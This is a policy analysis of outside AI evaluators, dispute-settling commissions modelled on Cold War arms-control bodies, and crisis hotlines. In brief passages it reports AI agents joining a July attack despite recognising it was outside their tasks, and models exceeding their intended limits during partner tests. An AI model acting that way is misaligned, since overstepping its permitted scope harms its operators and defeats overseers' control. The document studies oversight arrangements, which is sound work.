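The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to use independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping that promise. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the accord is voluntary, and companies still largely control what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. A company could therefore honour the accord with a four-month study of one subject, or with access as broad as METR's at Anthropic.

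California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act carry penalties, but they give outsiders quite different powers.

| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | The six companies that signed | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
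| Start | Signed September 2026; auditors due by the end of December | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Access for outsiders | Whatever the company agrees with its auditor | No right of entry; the company discloses how far it used outside evaluators | The European Commission, or experts it appoints, can demand documents and access to the model, including its source code |
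| Publication | Whatever the company agrees with its auditor | The company publishes its safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments, with redactions | The Commission must protect trade secrets |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has the strongest powers of the three. It can choose its own experts, and a company that refuses them access risks a fine. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the Commission would probably have struggled to compel access to it, though it could have asked about GPT-5.6 Sol. No law guarantees METR's access at Anthropic, but that access covers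 more of the company's internal work.

Anthropic backed SB 53 and similar transparency bills in other states, including SB 315 in Illinois. The Decoder reports that by June 2026 Amodei thought such bills were no longer enough. He called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also called for a government agency that could block a dangerous model. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added embedded evaluators to his list of what a law should require. Such a law would remove the biggest weakness of his original plan, which is that the host company can end it.

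### How independent the evaluators are

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and computing credit from the companies, according to its *Featured Research*. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with an AI company should evaluate it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but the people who run the joint business would still want to keep the partnership.

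Access matters more than money for a nonprofit like METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that, because METR depends on good relations with companies, it let participants leave the exercise silently, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and in some cases held back unflattering claims. Wijk and colleagues similarly admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it shows that a company can influence a draft without complaining about it.

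Public criticism does not always end an evaluator's relationship with a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is one company's response to one harsh review, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

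Publication rights are weakest where they would matter most. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the August report except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators could say whether any redaction had removed something important that the text did not mention, and they reported that none had. Transluce has less freedom, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It could not tell the public if it found signs of another attack like the one in July in an unreleased prototype.

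The field is also small, and people change employers and companies try to buy one another. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. He doesn't know whether the dismissals were justified, but even if they were, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

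Evaluators also need a right to return because, like observer missions, they depend on the host's continuing consent. OpenAI was not obliged to issue its second and third invitations, and the August investigation would have been much weaker without them. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, while a second METR project still depends on agreement about its scope. A better contract would let evaluators return whenever they identify missing data, and say so publicly if the company refused.

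### Why a foreign rival might want its own people there

If the July attack had hit a Chinese company, Beijing would have wanted to know whether anyone at OpenAI had ordered it. The investigators came close to answering that. They examined the agents' instructions and found agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. But OpenAI had collected the transcripts and vouched that it had removed nothing, and people from two American nonprofits had read them. The public report appeared more than six weeks after the attack, far too late to calm a crisis.

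A Chinese official would have further reasons for doubt. Amodei supports evaluators partly because they would allow the United States to slow down safely without losing its lead, and he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. OpenAI has voluntary testing agreements with the American and British governments, and its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this work as collaboration with "allied governments". Even if the evaluators are honest, Beijing therefore has no particular reason to rely on them, just as Washington would have little reason to rely on a Chinese auditor's report about a Chinese company.

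A multinational team would give the rival government a firsthand account of the evaluation. Its members could choose which records to examine, ask questions that a friendly evaluator had overlooked, and read passages that the company later removed from the public report. A company would also find it harder to drop such a team quietly, because the other government would notice. Egypt and Israel both trusted the United States, but Washington and Beijing have no obvious outsider they both trust, so each would probably need to choose some of the team's members.

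Letting in a good evaluator is risky because they learn a lot about a company's systems. American government testers working with OpenAI in 2025 found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, and their demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI was glad they found the flaws first, but it would not want a tester from a rival state to find them, because that person would still know about them whatever contract they had signed. Anthropic won't show even METR the architecture of its models. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can also count as exporting it, so a company might need a government licence before a team with foreign members could start.

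More outsiders also mean more places where something can go wrong. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests at two outside partners. Employees may also say less to a visitor who might report to a foreign government.

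These risks are probably too great for a multinational team with employee-like access. More plausibly, national evaluators would do the detailed work, and the multinational team would check a few facts about it, such as whether the evaluators got the records they asked for and how many requests the company refused. After an incident, the team could examine only the agents' instructions, not the rest of the company's research. To let the team confirm that the instructions had not been altered, the company would have to give it a digital fingerprint of the test records as they were created, before anyone knew an incident was coming.

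## Private commissions for settling compliance disputes

Parties to an agreement will eventually disagree about what an observer's or evaluator's finding means. The United States and the Soviet Union took such disagreements to the Standing Consultative Commission, which they created in December 1972. It handled questions about that year's Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The commission settled most of the complaints it received in the 1970s. In the 1980s it failed to settle a dispute over a radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia.

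### How a complaint moved through the commission

The U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) had each side send a commissioner, a deputy and staff to meet in Geneva at least twice a year. Either commissioner could call an extra session. Under the commission's 1973 regulations, the two commissioners took turns presiding and could exchange messages between sessions. They had to meet in private, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The commission had no outside chair and took no votes, so it could settle a matter only if both governments agreed.

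The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) gives the best account of the commission's work. It records a secret hearing and was declassified within two months. An American complaint began when intelligence analysts noticed something odd. An interagency working group compared the evidence with the treaty text, and the president decided whether to raise the matter. The commissioner then raised it with his Soviet counterpart, usually with advance notice, in terms that the intelligence agencies had cleared.

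The Soviet Union also complained about the United States, including about its shelters over Minuteman missile silos. From 1973, American crews working on the silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, up from 300 or 700 for earlier shelters. Soviet satellites could not see through the larger shelters, and the Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment from national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence). The United States said the shelters were only there to keep out the weather.

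In early 1977 both sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States made its shelters almost 50% smaller. The Soviet side said that even the smaller ones blocked its view. The United States replied that it did not need to do more, but it stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two governments banned such shelters in their next treaty, SALT II. The United States never admitted a violation, but Sidney Graybeal, its first commissioner, told the senators that this was the only real and legitimate complaint the Soviet Union had made.

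Other complaints ended in different ways. In 1973 American analysts saw new Soviet silos that would have been illegal if they were meant for missiles. The Soviet Union explained that they were launch-control posts, later intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977. When the United States complained that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon afterwards. After a dispute over a radar in Kamchatka, the two sides agreed on a list of Soviet test ranges. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted, before the Americans could raise it, that it had not finished dismantling 41 old launchers on time, and it completed the work by the new deadline.

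The State Department summarised these cases in July 1979, when the Carter administration was trying to persuade the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had a motive to make the commission look good. The summary still includes a case the commission could not settle. The Soviet SS-19 missile was much bigger than Washington had expected the Interim Agreement to allow, but the two sides had never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile, and the definition the Americans had announced on their own did not bind the Soviets. The commission could not add a limit that the negotiators had failed to get, and it left the matter to the SALT II talks.

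### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. In July 1983 American intelligence spotted a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast, across Soviet territory.

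Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, uses a leaked secret report to describe the first exchange. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty, and asked for construction to stop until they had resolved the dispute. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and said that the radar would track spacecraft. An agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted some radars used to track objects in space. Ellis answered that a radar in that place, facing that way, could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed. But it did fill an obvious gap in Soviet early warning.

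Soviet officials knew that he was right. In an internal Soviet note from December, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site mostly to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, explains that a legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had a harsh climate and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred to build inland and use space tracking as a cover story.

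The United States complained in the commission, in public and at summit meetings. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution calling on the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar, according to a report to Congress published by the Reagan Library (1987). Construction stopped that October. A month later six senior Soviet officials sent their leadership a memo, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987). They preferred to trade the radar against American ones in Greenland and Britain, and proposed dismantling its equipment only as a last resort, if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

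A formal review of the treaty in August 1988 came close to a settlement. Over lunch on 24 August, the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, privately conceded that the radar was in the wrong place, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. He later asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if Moscow gave way, and said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar. The United States insisted on a firm commitment to dismantle it, and the review ended on 31 August without one. The next day the Soviet delegation (1988) publicly repeated that the radar was for tracking space objects.

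Mikhail Gorbachev finally made an unconditional promise in September 1989 to dismantle the radar, which had never been switched on. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. This is only partly convincing, since he himself had signed the 1987 memo almost two years earlier. Dismantling had begun by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

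Krasnoyarsk is a poor test of private diplomacy because the Reagan administration had little faith in the commission. According to a 1983 news report in Papers Past, officials were reluctant to use it for their current complaints and leaked some of them instead. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, argued that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities and "the problem is violations" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). He had a point, because the commissioners could clear up a misunderstanding, but in 1983 each government understood what the other was saying. By 1989 the situation had changed because Gorbachev wanted a treaty cutting long-range missiles and the radar was an obstacle to it.

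### Later commissions and the naval reviews

The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2010 New START treaty on long-range weapons each had its own commission. Navies developed something similar for dangerous encounters at sea.

| Forum | Who met | How often | Secrecy | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission, 1972–2002 | US and Soviet commissioners with expert advisers | At least twice a year | Private unless both commissioners agreed | Ended when the United States left the ABM Treaty |
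| Special Verification Commission (INF), 1988–2019 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | When a party asked | Private | No session between 2003 and 2016 |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START), 2011–2026 | The United States and Russia | At least twice a year | Private, though some agreed decisions became public | No session after October 2021 |
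| Incidents at Sea review, since 1972 | Senior US and Soviet, later Russian, naval officers | Yearly | Private | The navies postponed the 1985 meeting after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, since 1998 | US and Chinese officers | Yearly, plus working groups | Private, with brief public statements | China cancelled talks in August 2022; they resumed in April 2024 |

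Washington publicly accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, but the treaty's commission did not meet about it until November 2016. The commission had been idle for 13 years, which broke no rule because the treaty did not require it to meet. New START did require meetings, so when Russia put off a session due in Cairo in late 2022, the United States was able to cite the missed session as a breach in itself. Russia still did not return, and it suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia had also complained for years that it could not confirm that the United States had converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers so that they no longer carried nuclear weapons, and that complaint was still unresolved.

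The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement gave the US and Soviet navies specific rules to discuss, such as bans on simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships and on shining searchlights at their bridges. After a close call, the navies exchanged reports through their attachés, and once a year admirals reviewed the accumulated cases. They only had to agree on narrow questions, such as whether a particular destroyer had come too close, and could leave the wider Cold War rivalry aside.

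The US–China agreement of 1998 set up talks without any such rules, though the two militaries agreed on some in 2014. They also disagree about whether American ships and aircraft should be operating near China's coast at all, which a meeting on safe distances can't settle. China has also cancelled meetings in protest over other matters, as it did after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the 1998 agreement as a model for AI talks and argue that dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. A drafter can control only the first two, and the record since 2022 suggests that the third matters most.

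### What privacy is good for, and what it costs

Privacy makes it easier to correct a mistake, as the MFO's private reports do in Sinai. Admitting in a closed room that 41 launchers were behind schedule did the Soviet Union very little harm. Graybeal told the senators that commissioners could also discuss an ambiguous case without outsiders immediately concluding that someone had violated the treaty and that it was falling apart.

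A private commission also protects the sources of a complaint. The American side raised the air-defence radar without revealing how it knew about it. Graybeal could not think of a case in which secrecy about intelligence had stopped the United States from raising an issue and defending its position. But he warned that the other side could use the commission to learn what American intelligence had missed. An AI company or government that answered every question in detail would risk giving away its own secrets to the side asking.

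Loss of face was also a large part of the Krasnoyarsk dispute by 1988. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought that the Americans were determined to make the Russians admit a major violation, and that the Russians were just as determined not to. U.S. State Department officials later advised Secretary of State George Shultz that the most plausible solution was for Moscow to dismantle the radar and reuse what it could, alongside a joint statement on the treaty. This would have let the Soviet Union comply without publicly admitting a violation.

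This confidentiality prevents the public from judging the result. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 1986 what the Soviet Union had said about Krasnoyarsk in the commission, a British minister replied that its proceedings were confidential, as Hansard (1986) records. The minutes of a June 1974 meeting, in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), became public only in 2003. American officials did brief several congressional committees, and Graybeal insisted that the commission could not veto a government's decision to publish. That is a reasonable compromise for a democracy, though it did nothing to inform Soviet citizens.

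Private talks can also take a long time. The question about the silos, one of the successes, took more than three years to close. The most serious drawback is that privacy can protect a government that knows it is in the wrong. In August 1988 Karpov could concede the point over lunch while his delegation kept denying it in public, and nobody outside the talks could hold him to it.

### When a complaint should leave the room

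A fixed deadline for making complaints public would have worked badly for the commission. If every complaint had gone public after six months, the United States would have accused the Soviet Union of building illegal missile silos when it was really building control posts.

A better rule would move a complaint to a wider body if the disputed activity continues and the accused party has either given an explanation that failed a check or refused a reasonable check. The complaint should move sooner if the activity will become hard to reverse before the talks can finish. The wider body should receive the question, the answer and any evidence the complaining side can safely disclose, but not the full record of the talks.

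Under this rule, the silo dispute would have stayed private because new evidence kept supporting the Soviet explanation, and the air-defence radar dispute would have stayed private because the activity stopped. The Krasnoyarsk dispute would have been escalated in 1983, when Ellis showed that a radar facing that way could not serve the purpose Starodubov claimed and construction continued anyway.

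A visit to the site would not have changed that. The Soviet Union let a group of Americans see the radar in 1987, and they said afterward that it was not a violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*. The State Department reasonably kept its position, because the problem was where the radar stood and which way it faced, and satellites had already established both.

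The rule identifies the right moment to escalate the Krasnoyarsk dispute, but it would not have ended the dispute by itself. Two parties to an agreement have no wider body to turn to, so they can only take a dispute to more senior officials or the public. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* recounts that Reagan raised Soviet compliance with Gorbachev in person in 1985 and 1986, without success. A larger agreement could send the case to a board that votes, but Iran's dispute with its nuclear inspectors shows that a vote doesn't secure access either.

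The pause that Ellis asked for might have helped. The Soviet Union kept building for four more years, and by 1988 Karpov was citing the expense as a reason to keep the radar. If the treaty had required construction to stop once a complaint went to a higher level, giving way would have cost the Soviet Union less. Better drafting would have helped too. American negotiators in Geneva concluded in 1988 that the cover story was possible only because the two sides had not agreed in 1972 on how to recognise a space-tracking radar, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. An AI agreement that exempted "research" or "inference" without specifying how to recognise it would risk the same problem.

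### A dispute over an undeclared training run

Suppose two countries, A and B, agree to declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations before it starts. B has declared a data centre with 20,000 chips as inference-only. A's satellites detect steady heat from it, day and night, for 60 days. Customer traffic usually drops at night, so this looks like training. In 60 days the chips could supply 28.8 million chip-hours, enough for about four runs at the limit.

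On day 1, A's commissioner writes to B's commissioner, naming the site and the dates and asking what the chips were doing. The letter does not mention satellites. B's government has to get the answer from the company that runs the data centre, so it needs a law that makes the company respond. On day 15, B's government replies that the company did ten training runs of 2 × 10²⁴ operations each, all well under the limit.

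The arithmetic is plausible, since ten such runs would use about 13.9 million chip-hours, but so far A has only B's word. The commissioners hold a special session on day 30, with an engineer from the company attending as one of B's advisers. They agree that inspectors will re-run segments of the logs on trusted computers. (Until that works reliably at such a site, the commissioners would have to make do with interviews and a supervised look at the logs.)

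By day 60 the segments match. The logs also show that six of the ten runs each started from the weights the previous run had produced. Together they used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the limit if the six count as one run. The agreement doesn't specify whether they do. B's company may have split the run on purpose, or it may have stopped now and then to look at the results, as developers often do.

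On day 75 the commissioners agree that training runs count as a single run when each starts from the previous one's weights. B files a late declaration without admitting a violation, and A withdraws its complaint. Both sign a record in their two languages. They keep the complaint private but publish the counting rule, because all other developers need to follow it.

If the segments had not matched, or if B had refused the check, while the chips were still training, A could have taken the dispute to ministers or to a board, and B would have had to pause the run. Developers save copies of a model during training, so B could resume later, but at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, idle chips would cost this site almost $1 million a day. A government could make up complaints to slow a rival down, so the agreement should probably make the complaining party pay for a pause that turns out to be unjustified.

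### Disputes between AI companies

Frontier developers have nothing like this for disputes with each other. The closest thing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is useful for warning each other, but the Forum, which its members fund, doesn't investigate them or rule on complaints about them.

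The arrangements made in 2026 don't seem to fill the gap. As publicly described, neither the White House accord nor the evaluator programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI let one company ask whether another has skipped a test it promised to run. A rival can't enforce California's SB 53 either, because only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under it. Companies can sue each other over contracts or stolen trade secrets, but a broken public promise about safety usually isn't grounds for either kind of suit.

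Competition law makes a private commission harder to build for companies than for states. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar ban. To settle a dispute about a training run, rivals might have to discuss its size, its cost and the model's release date, information that helps companies coordinate instead of compete. The remedy could be an even bigger problem, because if two companies agree that one of them will delay a model, they have agreed to restrict what customers can buy, whatever their reasons.

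A neutral go-between could deal with the first problem. One company would send it a complaint, the accused company would show it the records, and the complainant would learn only whether the accused company had kept its promise. The go-between could avoid much of the second problem by recommending only that a company keep a promise it had already made independently or stop claiming to keep it.

The National Advertising Division, part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, already works roughly like this for American advertisers. Companies can challenge a competitor's claims before it, and the advertiser can submit trade secrets that the challenger never sees. The division publishes the outcome and can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission, a government regulator, if a company won't take part or comply. In April 2025, in a case it opened itself, the division recommended that Apple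 change or drop advertising that said its new AI features were "available now". A frontier developer that advertised its safety testing could perhaps face a challenge there. But the division judges only advertising, and it is far from clear that a promise in a company's safety framework would count as advertising.

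## How crisis hotlines work and what their record shows

A consultative commission can take months to settle a complaint, but leaders in a military crisis may have only hours. In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the two governments spent much of that time getting letters between Washington and Moscow.

At 4:43 p.m. Moscow time (9:43 a.m. in Washington) on 26 October 1962, a messenger brought the US embassy a letter for President Kennedy from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The embassy had to translate the letter and send it by telegram. It went to the White House at 9:15 that evening, about eleven and a half hours after delivery, according to the State Department's copy of Khrushchev (1962), *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. Khrushchev once replied over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. Kennedy's advisers also had to guess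 at Moscow's intentions from letters that contradicted each other (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*), whereas a faster link would have let them ask.

### The Washington–Moscow link of 1963

A hotline needs a link that keeps working, a way to prove who sent a message, staff on duty at both ends, translation, someone with authority to reply, and regular tests. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) set up the first hotline and covered most of these needs in a few pages. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

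The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried only text, although it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Teleprinters in the two capitals exchanged messages over a cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. If the cable failed, operators could switch to a radio circuit through Tangier. A Finnish farmer cut the cable while ploughing in 1965. The Soviets wrote in Russian and the Americans in English, so each leader could choose his words exactly, and the receiving side translated them. Text also gave leaders time to read a message carefully before answering.

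To prevent forgery, each government prepared the coding tapes needed to read its own messages and gave them to the other government's embassy to pass on. If a message decoded properly, the operators could be fairly sure it came from someone with the matching tape.

Both governments promised to keep the line working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to the head of government. Neither promised to answer.

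Washington and Moscow later added satellite links, fax and, in 2008, email to their hotline. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, judged in 1991 that the line could not survive a nuclear exchange, which is when leaders would most need it to stop the fighting. CATALINK, a proposed crisis network for several countries, is meant to solve that problem.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

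In the early 1980s, US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted more than an emergency line between leaders, so they proposed centres where officials would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss each side's forces and doctrines. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up centres with a narrower role. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) explains that they mainly exchange notices required by treaties, such as warnings of missile launches, but can also send urgent messages of any kind.

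An American agency drafts each outgoing notice. Watch officers check its format and treaty compliance, other staff review it, and the centre sends it in English within a set time window, according to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. The officers also translate incoming notices and pass them to the agencies that need them. Most of this work needs no decision from a senior official, because the governments agreed on the formats in advance.

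The American centre occupies a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department. It has two backup sites, and its lines to Russia run through both satellites and undersea cables (Hammer 2023, *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*). A handful of officers are on duty at any time. Every two hours they exchange a test message with the Russian defence ministry, which confirms that the equipment works and that someone is awake at the other end.

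From 2017 to 2022 the two centres exchanged 12,892 notices under New START. This routine traffic helps in an emergency because the officer who receives an unusual message already knows the system and whom to call. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) recommend building a similar habit of routine contact around the planned US–China line for AI incidents.

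The channel has outlasted most of the agreements it was set up to support. After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, American officials expected its notices to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level, Hammer reports, but the test messages continued. The treaty expired in February 2026, but Russia says it is still committed to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* reports that the two militaries also kept a separate emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine.

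### What Washington and Moscow used the links for

The best-documented use of the 1963 hotline came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the superpowers backed opposite sides. They exchanged twenty messages, all now declassified. The United States explained the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, and President Johnson tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Washington also wanted Israel to stop fighting.

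On 10 June Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about a halt to Israeli operations in Syria "is not borne out". He threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The danger passed, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

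Miller concludes the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment, while Ball thought the same exchange may have prevented a confrontation. They could both be right, because Kosygin's message raised the tension but also showed Johnson how close Moscow was to acting. Another drawback was that the leaders took no account of a key meeting between their diplomats, because reports of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages.

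The two governments used the line again in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov nonetheless describe as a near collision between the superpowers. The United States has also used it to apply pressure. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", as he put it in his memoirs. President Carter said he used it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to send the toughest message of his presidency.

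The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers provided a clearer example of reassurance. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert, but the attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage instead sent a message through the centres that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message probably helped, although the Russians could also see on television why the United States had raised its alert level.

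Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a 1995 incident in which Norway launched a research rocket that Russian early-warning crews took for a possible threat. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the defence ministry. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Sending the notice through the Russian centre, which is inside the defence ministry, would have removed the need for the foreign ministry to pass it on.

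### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have one line between their foreign ministries and another between the officers who direct their military operations. Officers can use the military line to settle a border incident before politicians have to take a public position on it.

A hotline doesn't help if leaders are unwilling to use it. *Global Nuclear (Back-Up) Hotline* (2021) reports that India's prime minister did not take a call from his Pakistani counterpart during the 2019 crisis, mainly for domestic political reasons. The article recommends that nuclear-armed states agree on procedures for answering calls and practise them in calm periods, so that taking a call no longer looks like a political concession. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan prepared to retaliate, and the two countries reportedly did not use their hotline. The United States has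 sometimes stepped in to reduce the risk of conflict between them, most recently in spring 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence establishments in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews what happened when the United States tried to reach China in a crisis.

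| Year | Crisis | How the Americans made contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized a US underwater drone | Radio messages to the ship | The crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
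| 2020 | China feared that President Trump would start a conflict before the election | The top US general, Mark Milley, used the defence link | Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory | Austin called on the defence link | China refused the call |

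Some of these attempts did not use a hotline, but in most of them the technology was clearly not the problem. The balloon case is the clearest failure, because Washington believed the two sides had set up the defence link for just this kind of event. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

In 2020, by contrast, China thought an American attack might be imminent and wanted to hear that it wasn't. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon about this fear, so Milley knew what he needed to say.

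China suspended military contacts after Pelosi's visit and in November 2023 agreed to restore them, but the two sides have used them little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In September 2026 the governments agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication. Their militaries discussed it and related matters in Washington on 2 and 3 November, at the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication, according to China's defence ministry in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Going by past experience, a signed memorandum would be weak evidence that anyone will answer in the next crisis.

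### The cyber links

The United States and Russia agreed on a cyber hotline in 2013, and their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers began exchanging notices about cyber incidents that year. The American centre also exchanges cyber notices with members of the OSCE. From 2017 to 2022 it handled only 26 cyber notices across the two arrangements, compared with almost 13,000 notices under New START. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, it first used the OSCE arrangement to report on SolarWinds, a major hacking campaign discovered in 2020.

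The United States and China set up a hotline on cybercrime and related issues in 2016. Freeman and McFarland mention it but do not record any use of it.

Governments may have good reasons to send few cyber notices. A country that describes an attack in detail shows the suspected attacker what its defenders have found. New START dealt with this problem by specifying exactly what each notice had to contain, but countries have much more discretion over what to put in a cyber notice.

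### Does a hotline make crises safer?

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that quick, clear messages stop governments from mistaking an accident or a precaution for an attack. Their claim covers only unintended escalation. When Russia hints at using nuclear weapons to frighten the West, as they believe it has done over Ukraine, a hotline can't help much because there is no misunderstanding to clear up.

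Chinese leaders, by contrast, seem to regard hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that make the United States more willing to take risks, according to Freeman and McFarland. If American commanders know they can explain a collision afterwards, they may send spy planes closer to the Chinese coast. Agreeing on how to manage such encounters could also look like accepting that the planes have a right to be there.

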